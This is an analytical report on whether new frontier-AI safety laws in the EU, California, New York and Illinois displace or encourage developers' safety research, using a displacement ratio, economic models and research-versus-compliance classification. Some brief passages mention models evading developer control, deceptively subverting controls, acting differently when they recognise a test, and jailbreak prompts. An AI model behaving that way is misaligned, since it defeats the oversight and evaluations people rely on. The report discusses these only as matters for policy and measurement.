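# Indicators of whether regulation crowds out or crowds in AI safety research

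## What crowding out and crowding in mean, and which rules are at issue

AI safety research produces new general knowledge about how to keep AI systems from doing harm, such as better ways to catch a model deceiving its developers or to measure how much a model helps someone who wants to build a biological weapon. Much of it happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies now also have legal duties concerning the same risks. The European Union has required them since August 2025, and California since January 2026, to assess what their models could do, document the findings and report certain incidents to the authorities. Similar requirements take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027.

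Meeting these duties involves a good deal of compliance work, meaning routine testing, documentation and filing that satisfies a legal duty and adds nothing to general knowledge. This work takes staff, money and computing power. Some of the people who can do it well are safety researchers, and doing it leaves them less time for research. The duties could also encourage research, because a company that must show regulators how it measures a risk has a reason to pay for better measurements.

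An obligation crowds out safety research when it leads a company to do less of it than it would have done without the obligation, and crowds it in when it leads the company to do more. Researchers can't observe what the same company would have done over the same period without the obligation, so they have to estimate this counterfactual, which is the source of most of the difficulty in this subject.

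Crowding out and crowding in describe a law's effect on research, not whether the law is good overall. A law could crowd out some research and still make the public safer if the routine tests it requires stop a dangerous release that the lost research would not have stopped.

### Where the terms come from

The terms "crowding out" and "crowding in" come from a long debate among economists about whether government funding for research and development (R&D) leads companies to spend less of their own money on it, or more. If a defence ministry funds a radar project that a manufacturer would have paid for anyway, public money replaces private money, which economists call substitution or crowding out. If the project teaches the manufacturer something that makes its other projects more promising, the manufacturer may spend more of its own money on R&D, which economists call complementarity or crowding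 in.

*Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999; published in *Research Policy* in 2000) is the standard review of the evidence. It models a company that ranks its possible research projects by expected return and funds them in order until the next project would earn less than the cost of funding it. In this model, a policy can change how much research the company does by changing what the projects earn, what the money costs, or both. Safety regulation fits the model imperfectly. It may raise the return on safety research, because the company needs the results to launch a product, and it may raise the cost, because the experts are busy or more expensive.

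A subsidy gives a company money and a regulation costs it money, so the effect sizes these economists estimated do not carry over to AI regulation, though the measurement problems they faced do.

Higher wages can lead a company to spend more on research and get less of it. David and colleagues discuss a 1998 study by the economist Austan Goolsbee, who found that increases in American public R&D spending significantly raised the average wages of scientists and engineers. If AI regulation raises the pay of people who know how to test models for dangerous abilities, a company's safety budget could grow every year while its research output shrinks, and anyone who looked only at the budget would mistake this for crowding in.

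The results also depended heavily on whether economists studied firms or whole industries. Of the 33 sets of results David and colleagues assembled, 11 showed net substitution. These included 9 of the 19 that covered firms or units within firms, but only 2 of the 14 that covered whole industries or countries. They had theoretical reasons to expect such a gap. A promising technology attracts public and private money at the same time, so the two rise together across an industry whether or not either causes the other, and higher wages inflate both totals. Similarly, an alarming new AI capability could prompt legislators to regulate and companies to hire safety researchers in the same year. Industry-wide totals would then make regulation look more helpful than it was.

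They declined to treat the tally as an answer. Their main complaint was that economists in this field seldom specified the "experiment" they had in mind. Few of the studies stated which observations would show that public and private research are substitutes, and which would show that they are complements, if one could vary government policy at will. One entry in the review illustrates the consequences. A 1988 study by Frank Lichtenberg followed 167 American firms from 1979 to 1984. When he compared each firm with itself over time, federal money and private research rose together. For the same firms and years, he also used instrumental variables, a statistical method that tries to isolate changes in federal money unrelated to the firm's own plans, and found that federal money displaced private research.

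### The displacement ratio

The displacement ratio puts a number on the trade between research and compliance. It is the number of units of safety research lost per unit of compliance work added, with both measured against the counterfactual:

d = −(R − R₀) / (C − C₀)

R is the number of safety researchers at the company after the rule takes effect, and C is the number of compliance staff. R₀ and C₀ are the numbers it would have had on the same date without the rule. A ratio of 1 means full crowding out, with one fewer safety researcher for every compliance worker the rule added. A ratio between 0 and 1 means partial crowding out. At 0 the rule has not changed the number of safety researchers, and a negative ratio means crowding in. The ratio can also exceed 1, for example if researchers who dislike the paperwork resign.

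Suppose a company has 160 safety researchers and 40 compliance staff before a rule, and 180 researchers and 70 compliance staff after it. Assume for now that it would have kept 40 compliance staff without the rule, so the rule added 30 compliance posts.

If research would have stayed at 160, then d = −(180 − 160) / (70 − 40) = −20/30, or −0.67. The company gained two researchers for every three additional compliance staff, which is crowding in. If research would have grown to 200, then d = −(180 − 200) / (70 − 40) = 20/30, or +0.67. The company lost two researchers for every three additional compliance staff, which is partial crowding out. An outsider would observe the same numbers in both cases.

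A before-and-after comparison therefore cannot settle whether the rule crowds research in or out, because it sets R₀ at 160, which assumes that the company would have hired no researchers over the period without the rule. For a company that was already growing, this assumption biases the result toward crowding in. The result switches from crowding in to crowding out when R₀ passes 180, which corresponds to growth of 12.5 percent without the rule. At growth of about 31 percent, R₀ is 210 and crowding out is complete. The pre-trend, the direction in which the number was moving before the obligation began, is the obvious source of a better guess, though the company might not have kept hiring at its old pace.

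The staff mix doesn't distinguish crowding in from crowding out either, because the share of researchers in the combined staff fell from 80 percent before the rule to 72 percent after it in both cases. Total staff also rose from 200 to 250 in both cases. The rule accounts for all 50 new posts in the crowding-in case but only 10 in the crowding-out case, where the company would have reached 240 without it.

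C₀ is easy to forget, but it needs as much care as R₀. If the company would have raised its compliance staff to 55 anyway, because customers or investors wanted risk documents, then the rule added only 15 compliance posts, and the two answers become −1.33 and +1.33. The first answer, which had looked like partial crowding out, now means that the company lost more than one researcher per compliance post, even though none of the research figures changed.

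This is a realistic worry. In the opening findings of its law, California's legislature wrote that the major developers were already voluntarily publishing safety frameworks as an industry best practice (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). For such a company, C may be very close to C₀. If C₀ were 68 in the example, the ratio would be plus or minus 10, even though the law had barely changed the company's compliance staff. In such cases it is better to report the changes in research and compliance separately than to divide one by the other.

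The formula also requires classifying every employee as R or C, which is awkward when one project both meets a legal duty and produces a new method.

### What the laws require, and from when

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and heavier duties on those whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission lists both in *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A Code of Practice sets out one way to meet the heavier duties, and companies that don't sign it must show compliance another way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises the Code and California's SB 53 for laboratory staff in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

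The American laws have a similar structure, and their main duties fall on the largest developers. California's came first, and New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements, including published frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The Illinois General Assembly provides the full text of SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Rule | What a developer must do | From when | Source |
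|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Draw up technical documentation; implement a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content | August 2, 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | European Commission; Kodama and Chen |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, and report serious incidents | August 2, 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | European Commission; Kodama and Chen |
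| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter (signatories) | Evaluate models with adequately resourced teams; generally bring in independent external evaluators for a new model; set and meet a security goal; report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | Kodama and Chen |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; publish a transparency report with each new model; send the state a summary of risks from internal use, by default every three months; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if they threaten imminent death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 | AGORA |
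| New York RAISE Act | Publish a frontier AI framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; other duties close to California's | January 1, 2027 | Kodama and Chen; Davis Polk |
| Illinois SB 315, first stage | File a disclosure statement and pay a fee; publish a transparency report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if they threaten imminent death or serious injury | January 1, 2027 | Illinois General Assembly |
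| Illinois SB 315, second stage | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire an independent auditor every year | January 1, 2028; for the audit, 90 days after a company first qualifies, if that is later | Illinois General Assembly |

A frontier AI framework is a company's written protocol for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risks. California and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The EU Code covers similar risks and adds harmful manipulation.

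SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, and most California bills signed in one year take effect on January 1 of the next, according to GovBuddy's *SB 53*. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". A 2026 amendment brought it closer to California's law, effective January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's duties could still grow, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The EU has also amended the AI Act, through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, but Article 53, which contains the duties for all general-purpose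 models, remains in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*.

These gaps between signature and start affect R₀ and C₀ because companies can hire before a duty begins. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026), nearly 18 months before the audit requirement starts. A headcount from December 2027 would probably already include people hired to prepare for the audits. Using it as the "before" figure would understate the compliance work that the law added and miss any research that companies had already given up.

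The laws also overlap, so a later one may add little. A company that already follows a published framework in California has done most of what New York will require, apart from faster incident reports and, on Kodama and Chen's reading, a more detailed framework. The amount of work also varies between companies under the same law. SB 53 sets no minimum amount of testing, but it binds each company to the approach described in its own framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company with an ambitious framework therefore takes on more compliance work than one with a vague framework. The reporting does not always need a new document, either. Developers can put what the transparency report requires into a system card, the account of tests, risks and safeguards that they publish with a model, and many had already been publishing system cards.

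The EU Code regulates safety work more directly. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, it calls for evaluators to have adequate computing power, staff and engineering support, and recommends giving them at least 20 business days with a model before release. Signatories also commit to giving their risk management teams appropriate resources. Of the rules in force in October 2026, the Code is the most likely to change staff numbers at a company that already published a framework and system cards.

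Illinois's audit requirement will be the clearest addition when it takes effect. No earlier American state AI law has one, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Each year an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer must examine whether the developer has substantially complied and assess its internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor's staff will do much of this compliance work, so a count of the developer's compliance staff will miss it. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Developers' research teams want to hire the same people, so a developer could lose researchers to its auditors while its compliance department hardly grows.

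## How obligations could shrink or enlarge safety research

A legal duty could shrink a developer's safety research through several channels, for example by drawing researchers away to an auditing firm, and some duties could enlarge it. Each channel first changes something different, such as who works on what, where the computing power goes or how much it costs to hire a good researcher, so the best indicator depends on which channel is at work.

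Direct evidence is thin because the laws are so new. The most detailed first-hand account is about a similar but voluntary policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which originally tied the training and release of more dangerous models to specific safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) described how the original policy had helped and hurt the company's safety work. He works at Anthropic and led the rewriting of the policy, so he has a stake in showing that the old version had faults. A company can also rewrite a voluntary policy when it likes, but it can't rewrite a statute.

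### How research could shrink

The people who can test a model for dangerous abilities are often those who study those abilities. Hiring takes months, so the quickest way to meet a new duty is to reassign them. Their work changes first, while headcount and spending stay the same, and then their research projects slow or stop. The company starts recruiting, and if its rivals face the same deadline, they compete for the same people and pay rises. Publications fall last, because papers report work done months earlier. Karnofsky saw a risk of this at Anthropic, writing that safety-minded staff often do much of the work that such policies create, and that complying can divert them from what should be their top priorities.

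The amount of safety research lost to compliance depends on who can do the work. A lawyer can file an incident report and a software engineer can rerun an established test, and neither would otherwise have been doing safety research. But when a new model scores low on a biology test, someone has to judge whether it really can't help build a weapon or whether the testers prompted it poorly, and the people who can judge that are mostly researchers. Higher pay should gradually draw engineers in from other fields, so the loss could be largest in the first year or two.

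Required testing can shrink safety research when the safety budget is fixed, even if qualified people are plentiful. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The reference scenario gives them 50, 5 and 45 percent, which are assumptions, not estimates for any company. Suppose a law requires tests that use 1 percent of the company's computing power. If management keeps the total for safety, including the tests, at 5 percent, safety research drops to 4 percent and loses a fifth of its computing power. If management takes the 1 percent from customers instead, they lose about 2 percent of their computing power and safety research loses none.

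Gan asks whether extra computing for safety should come at the expense of customers or capability research, which assumes that safety's share will rise. To judge crowding out, we need to know whether that share rises at all. There is usually room to raise it. Gan cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of spending on computing power went to things other than serving paying customers.

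The pressure on safety research could also ease as a company grows. In Gan's scenario, total computing power doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share provides twice as much after half a year. Tests that used 1 percent at the start would then use half a percent if they stayed the same size, but they will probably grow because more capable models need more elaborate tests.

Reports take up the time of a few senior people, which a headcount doesn't show. Suppose a lead researcher spends three days on each of the four summaries of internal risks that California requires by default every year, and two weeks on the documents for each of three new models. That is 42 working days, nearly a fifth of a working year. Fewer new projects start, and junior researchers wait longer for decisions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that companies track how their researchers allocate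 their time, to find out how automating AI research affects human oversight. The same records would show how much time goes on legal reports.

Obligations can also change the subject of safety research without changing its size. Anthropic's summary of the compliance framework it published under California's SB 53 lists cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The list closely follows the law's definition of catastrophic risk. It doesn't include harmful manipulation, which the EU Code covers but California's definition leaves out. A researcher can point to a legal deadline when proposing a project on a listed risk, but not when proposing one on manipulation. The choice of new projects changes first, then the expertise the company hires for, and later its publications, but the displacement ratio would stay at 0 throughout.

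Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's policy led the company to concentrate its security work on protecting its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and especially on limiting how fast data could leave its network. He worries that this displaced many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected against a wider range of threats. He also warns that people who think a requirement is unreasonable will follow its wording and ignore its purpose.

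Whether this drift does harm depends on what researchers would have studied otherwise. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the EU's list of systemic risks. Most of the questions concerned bias, unreliability or hallucination (a model's tendency to state falsehoods as fact). The abilities that most worry safety researchers went untested. The count excludes private tests that developers may run, but it suggests that researchers already favoured topics that are easy to measure. A law that pushed them towards neglected risks would improve the mix, even if it narrowed the range of topics.

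### How research could grow

A legal requirement can protect a safety team that the company would otherwise cut. This protection has no visible effect until money runs short or a rival pulls ahead. If the safety team then stays the same size while the rest of the company shrinks, that may be crowding in, since the team might have shrunk too without the requirement.

Voluntary policies protect less than legal obligations do. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause development whenever that was necessary to keep risks low. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company's main reason was that it would fall behind if it slowed down to add safeguards and others didn't.

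Of the current rules, the EU Code's commitment on resources for risk management teams comes closest to a legal floor. It covers only teams that do the required work, so a company could keep those teams intact and cut researchers who study something else. Karnofsky observes that regulators find it much easier to require what developers already do. If he is right, most legal floors will be at or below current practice, so they can prevent cuts but won't lead to new hiring.

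Some duties require tests that nobody has built yet. *Bench-2-CoP* found examples of such gaps and calls for new evaluation infrastructure. A company facing such a duty first hires or contracts people to build the tests. This is hybrid work, because it meets the duty and produces a new method, and it should lead to papers on evaluation methods.

Karnofsky describes something similar at Anthropic, where researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, a defence against prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. They prioritised this work largely because the company's policy created pressure to make such tricks fail. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether the goal deserved all the effort it received. This is the best available evidence for crowding in, but it comes from one company's voluntary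 policy, and the company may have diverted the effort from other safety research.

The difficulty of the target seems to matter a lot. Karnofsky thinks that targets work when they are ambitious but achievable. The next level of Anthropic's old policy seemed to require protecting model weights against state-backed attackers, which he considered impossible within about two years unless the company paused or drastically slowed its work. The urgency disappeared. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold would also have been extremely damaging to the company, so staff felt pressure to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions because of this. Still, a law that makes crossing a threshold very damaging could discourage companies from doing the research that would show whether they had crossed it. SB 53 sets no minimum amount of testing, so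 it carries little of this risk but also gives companies little reason to invent new tests.

A rule that binds a company's rivals can make it easier for the company to fund safety research. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI developers underfund this research because it has large upfront costs, rivals can use the results without paying for them, and companies are racing for market share. If a law makes every large developer spend money on safety, none loses ground by doing so. The first effect would be in companies' budget discussions, where competition would no longer be a reason to cut the safety team.

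Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before it became law. One would expect this from a company that wants its rivals to face the same costs, but also from one that already did most of what the law requires. A common rule doesn't stop rivals from using each other's results. If one developer builds a test that satisfies regulators, the others can copy it, and the industry gets one new method when it might have had five.

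Once several developers publish frameworks and transparency reports, academics and nonprofits can compare them, check the methods and point out what is missing. Papers by outsiders then increase before anything changes inside the companies. This isn't crowding in as defined here, because the developers aren't doing more research themselves, but criticism may lead them to do more later.

Writing a report can also help the people who write it. Karnofsky worked on Anthropic's public account of its safeguards against misuse, and found that collecting the information in one place showed the company where it was weakest. Staff who later wanted to change those safeguards knew they would have to explain the change in the next update. So some of the time senior researchers spend on reports may improve their research, though how much depends on how frank the reports are. Trout notes that critics of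 regulation through insurance cite insurers who encouraged clients to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. A company whose lawyers draft its risk reports with liability in mind may leave outsiders little to study.

### Two formal models of safety floors

Two theoretical papers reach different conclusions about whether a minimum safety standard, or floor, can lead companies to invest less in safety. Both describe a supply chain in which a provider builds a general-purpose model and other companies adapt it for particular uses, such as a travel agency's chatbot.

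Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model one provider and one specialist company. The two agree on how to split the revenue. The provider then raises the model's safety to some level β₀, and the specialist raises it further to β₁. Revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety, and each company's costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes:

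Provider's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here δ is the provider's share of the revenue, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the costs. In the paper's main example r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1. If the companies also split the revenue equally, then without regulation the provider raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. The provider would earn less, 0.125, if it did nothing, because the specialist would still add only 0.25 and revenue would halve.

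Suppose a regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49. The provider can then do no safety work, knowing that the law will make the specialist do it all. The specialist complies because it still makes a profit of 0.0049. The provider's profit rises to 0.245, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor below the unregulated level lowers safety in this way however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets some of it.

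Floors on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, final safety doubles to 1 and each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation. They could not have achieved this by agreement alone, because once the provider had reached 0.5, the specialist would have made more money by stopping at 0.75. The law commits each company to doing its part, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

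Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider and several downstream firms that compete with each other. Investment means collecting more data for safety training, which makes costly accidents less likely. Each downstream firm has a target level of safety, k_m, which depends on what accidents and training cost it. The firm buys whatever the provider hasn't already supplied:

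Firm's own investment = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

The term n^ρ is the provider's investment, discounted because general training data fits a firm's use less well than the firm's own data would. A floor below the target changes nothing, since firms reach the target anyway. A floor above it makes the firms invest more, and the provider invests at least as much as before. A floor on the provider doesn't lower total investment either. But strict floors reduce profits, so firms might stop using the AI model or the provider might leave the market.

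Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler costs and its lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. Two features seem especially important. First, when the provider does less in Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist doesn't make up the shortfall unless a floor forces it to, so a weak floor gives the provider a new way to shirk. Tsoy's firms make up the shortfall anyway, at least as far as their target. Second, Laufer and colleagues' companies divide the revenue before anyone invests, whereas Tsoy's provider negotiates its fees after investing, so it earns lower fees if it leaves more work to its customers.

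Neither result transfers easily to the laws on frontier developers. The safety floor that backfires applies only to the downstream company, while SB 53 and the EU Code put their duties on the provider. In one of Laufer and colleagues' numerical examples, a floor on the provider alone raised safety slightly. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, which these laws mainly address.

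The two papers disagree about whether floors can reduce safety investment, but both models treat that investment as a single total and don't address how a company divides it between research and compliance. A company could satisfy a floor by moving people from research to routine testing, and research would shrink while the total held steady or rose. The companies in Tsoy's model do no research at all and invest only by buying more data for known training methods.

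### What each explanation predicts

The table compares crowding out and crowding in with two other explanations for a change in the indicators. A company might give existing jobs new titles, or the whole company might start growing faster for unrelated reasons. Each entry shows how an indicator would move relative to its pre-trend if only one of these were happening, though several usually will be at once. The last column counts required tests as safety work, as a company probably would.

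| Explanation | Research staff | Compliance staff | Pay of safety experts | Papers on topics the law does not require | Share of compute given to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding out through talent | Down | Up | Up | Down, after a delay | Flat, or up because of required tests |
| Crowding out through budget | Flat or down | Up | Flat | Down, after a delay | Flat, with tests taking more of it |
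| Crowding in | Up | Up | Up | Up, or flat if new work is all on required topics | Up |
| Relabelling of existing jobs | Down on paper | Up on paper | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Growth of the whole company | Up | Up | Up | Up | Flat |

No single indicator can separate crowding in from company growth. Staff, pay and papers can rise in either case. Growth alone needn't raise safety's share of compute, but required tests can. A growing company could therefore show increases in all four indicators even if the law led it to do no extra research. Separating crowding in from growth would require figures that split safety compute between research and required tests. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* includes the distribution of compute in its list of figures that governments could collect confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals, but a single total for safety wouldn't be enough.

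Staff counts can't show whether compliance work is drawing people away from safety research or companies are only relabelling research jobs as compliance jobs, because research posts fall and compliance posts rise in both cases. Researchers' pay and the number of papers published should help, since neither changes when a company only changes job titles. Pay is also the clearest indicator of whether a shortage of people or a fixed budget is holding research back. But a rise in pay alone is weak evidence of crowding out, because crowding in and company growth can also cause it.

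## Separating research from compliance work

Every indicator of crowding out depends on which safety work counts as research. If two companies have identical evaluation teams, but one classifies its team as research and the other as compliance, their staff numbers will make it look as if the same law affected them very differently. Anyone who compares companies, or one company before and after a law, needs a written rule for classifying the work consistently.

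Government statisticians already have such a rule for R&D in general. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), which an organisation of mostly wealthy countries publishes as guidance for national surveys, defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new uses for it. An activity has to meet five criteria, at least in principle:

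- Novel: it aims at findings that are new to the company and not already in use in its industry. Copying a rival's test doesn't qualify.
- Creative: it pursues ideas that improve on existing knowledge. A new way of doing a common task can qualify, but a routine change can't.
- Uncertain: nobody can say precisely at the start what will come out of it, or how much time and money it will take.
- Systematic: the company plans it, budgets for it and keeps records.
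- Transferable or reproducible: the people doing it write it down so that other researchers can build on it. A company may keep the results secret, so unpublished research counts.

The OECD excludes from R&D both routine tests, "even if undertaken by R&D personnel", and routine compliance with regulations. The classification therefore depends on the task, not the job title of the person doing it. Staff at a public laboratory are doing R&D when they devise a new or substantially improved way of testing, but not when they check products against a standard.

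### Sorting the tasks

Most safety work can be sorted by asking whether the task meets the five criteria and whether a legal duty now covers that kind of task. A task that meets the criteria is research if no duty covers it and hybrid work if one does. A task that fails the criteria is compliance work if a duty covers it, and otherwise it is not counted.

Investigators should apply today's list of duties to the periods both before and after a law took effect. If they counted developers' existing tests and system cards as compliance only from the day the law took effect, compliance would appear to jump overnight, although nobody was doing anything different. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* helps with this by matching passages in public documents from more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards, to the safety and security measures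 in a draft of the EU Code. A match doesn't show that a company complied, but it does show that the company described doing something similar before the Code was final.

The table applies the rule to six tasks that the laws create or encourage.

| Task | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running a standard evaluation on a new model | Compliance | The method already exists, and the result is a score for one model |
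| Designing a new evaluation for a required risk assessment | Hybrid | The method is new and might not work, and a duty covers the assessment |
| Writing a risk report | Compliance, except the first write-up of new findings | Most of the report collects results that the company already has |
| Filing an incident report | Compliance | Staff pass known facts to an authority |
| Supporting an outside auditor | Compliance | Staff hand over existing records and answer questions |
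| Building a safety case | Hybrid now, compliance once companies can reuse a template | Nobody has settled how to make such a case for advanced AI |

None of the six is purely research, because each can help meet a legal duty. Designing an evaluation for a risk that no law covers would be purely research.

It is hard to say whether a standard evaluation counts as R&D, because the OECD's medical examples support both answers. Routine blood tests are not R&D, but a special programme of blood tests for patients taking a new drug is. By convention, the first three phases of clinical trials can also count as R&D, even though a company has to complete them before it may manufacture the drug. A developer could argue that testing a new model resembles testing a new drug, since the product is new and nobody knows the result in advance. On that argument, nearly all testing before release would count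 as research.

Counting standard evaluations as research because clinical trials count is too generous for this purpose. The OECD adopted its clinical trials convention to make national statistics comparable, but these indicators are meant to track general knowledge about how to keep AI systems from doing harm. A developer that runs an existing test mainly learns about one model, which it will soon replace. Readers who find the comparison with drug trials convincing can treat standard evaluations as hybrid work and see how much the results change.

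A routine task can also turn into research. The OECD uses the term "feedback" R&D for work on technical problems that appear after a product has gone into production and that existing knowledge can't solve. If a standard evaluation gives an odd result because the model behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test, rerunning the evaluation is compliance work, but finding out how the model recognises tests is hybrid work. Incident reporting can lead to research in the same way. METR's summary of the rules lists a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls among the incidents that a developer must report. Writing the report might take an afternoon, but working out why the model did it could take months and produce very useful safety research.

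Audits involve less research than one might expect. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend giving auditors access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Providing this access takes experts' time and teaches them little. Brundage and colleagues also describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. Reaching them would take new methods, possibly including AI tools that analyse information too sensitive for the auditor to see directly. Developing such tools is research today, but it would become hybrid work if a law required audits that deep. Illinois's audit, which checks compliance and internal controls, doesn't appear to go that far.

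A safety case is a developer's step-by-step argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments and the conditions under which they hold. Its illustrative objective is a probability below one in 10 million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The evidence might include standard test results, which are compliance work. But someone also has to explain why those results justify such a low probability, and there is no established method for doing so.

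The main duties in the American laws don't include writing a safety case. But California holds a company to its own published safety framework, so a promise in that framework to write safety cases could become a legal duty. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their frameworks.

### Is the required work mostly research?

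Some observers believe that most of what developers currently do to comply is applied research on evaluations, the kind reported in system cards, and that researchers are generally happy to do it. They conclude that the laws displace little research. Nobody has published a count to support this, but two of the works above make part of it plausible. Buhl and colleagues write that the method for safety cases is at an early stage and that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous abilities, so a company that has to defend such a system has no established procedure to follow.

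Anthropic ran into this problem under its voluntary policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky explains that the company switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, despite much effort, including a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Under a law, a trial like this would be both research and compliance work, and no existing test could have replaced it.

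Others worry that the work becomes repetitive. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only confirm what a company has already decided. They don't think researchers on AI safety cases intend this, and they credit the researchers' testing methods with significant rigour. But they worry that developers could produce paper safety if they argue for a model's safety only at the point of release, without examining how they designed and trained it. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that auditing could "devolve into a checkbox exercise". Neither group claims that today's required tests only repeat known methods.

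The argument for that stronger claim is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a team spends 60 working days designing an evaluation and 10 days running it on each new model. If the company releases three models in the first year, two-thirds of the team's 90 days go on research. If it releases three more in the second year, the team spends 30 days running the same evaluation and does no research. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how quickly evaluations go out of date. The research share stays high if each generation of models needs new evaluations, but falls towards zero if regulators and companies settle on a standard set.

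Standardisation would help regulators compare models, but it would also speed up this decline. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* considers what would follow if the EU's AI Office required a standard evaluation summary in every Model Report, which the Code asks developers to prepare for each model. The summary would state the model version, the access evaluators had, the methods they used to draw out the model's abilities and the statistical tests they applied. Filling it in would be compliance work, but it would also let outsiders see which methods a company had used before, information they need to separate research from compliance work.

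For now, the applied research view is probably closer to the truth at the companies with the most capable models, where the methods are least settled. But required work can still displace other research. A researcher who designs a required biology test is doing research, and may have dropped a different project to do it. Hybrid projects also contain a lot of work that isn't research. Karnofsky writes that much of the effort to make Anthropic's models resist trick prompts went into coordination. Staff had to build the Constitutional Classifiers into the company's products, keep them running cheaply, respond to customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who should be exempt, and make sure that partner companies ran the same protections. Counting the whole project as research would overstate the crowding in.

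### Relabelling

Relabelling means changing a researcher's title without changing their work. The company in the first section had 160 safety researchers and 40 compliance staff before the rule. Suppose it moves 10 of the researchers into a new regulatory assurance department, where they go on designing the same evaluations, and that its staffing would have stayed the same without the rule. A count based on titles gives 150 researchers and 50 compliance staff, so the displacement ratio is −(150 − 160) / (50 − 40) = 1. This indicates full crowding out, even though the company does as much research as before.

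The opposite error is harder to spot. If 10 researchers keep their titles but spend the whole year rerunning standard tests, a count of titles shows no change, even though the true ratio is 1. Companies have reasons to relabel staff in either direction. A company that wants regulators to see a well-staffed risk team may move researchers into it on paper, while one that wants to attract researchers may call its testers research scientists. The OECD sees a similar risk in R&D surveys, where organisations can present consultancy as research.

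The remedy is to classify tasks as research or compliance and divide each person's time between the two. The OECD does this for university staff, whose hours on non-research duties don't count towards R&D. The lead researcher in the previous section, who spent nearly a fifth of the year on legal reports, would count as about 0.8 of a researcher and 0.2 of a compliance worker. This method requires time records or interviews, which outsiders can rarely get. Job descriptions are a weaker substitute, though better than job titles.

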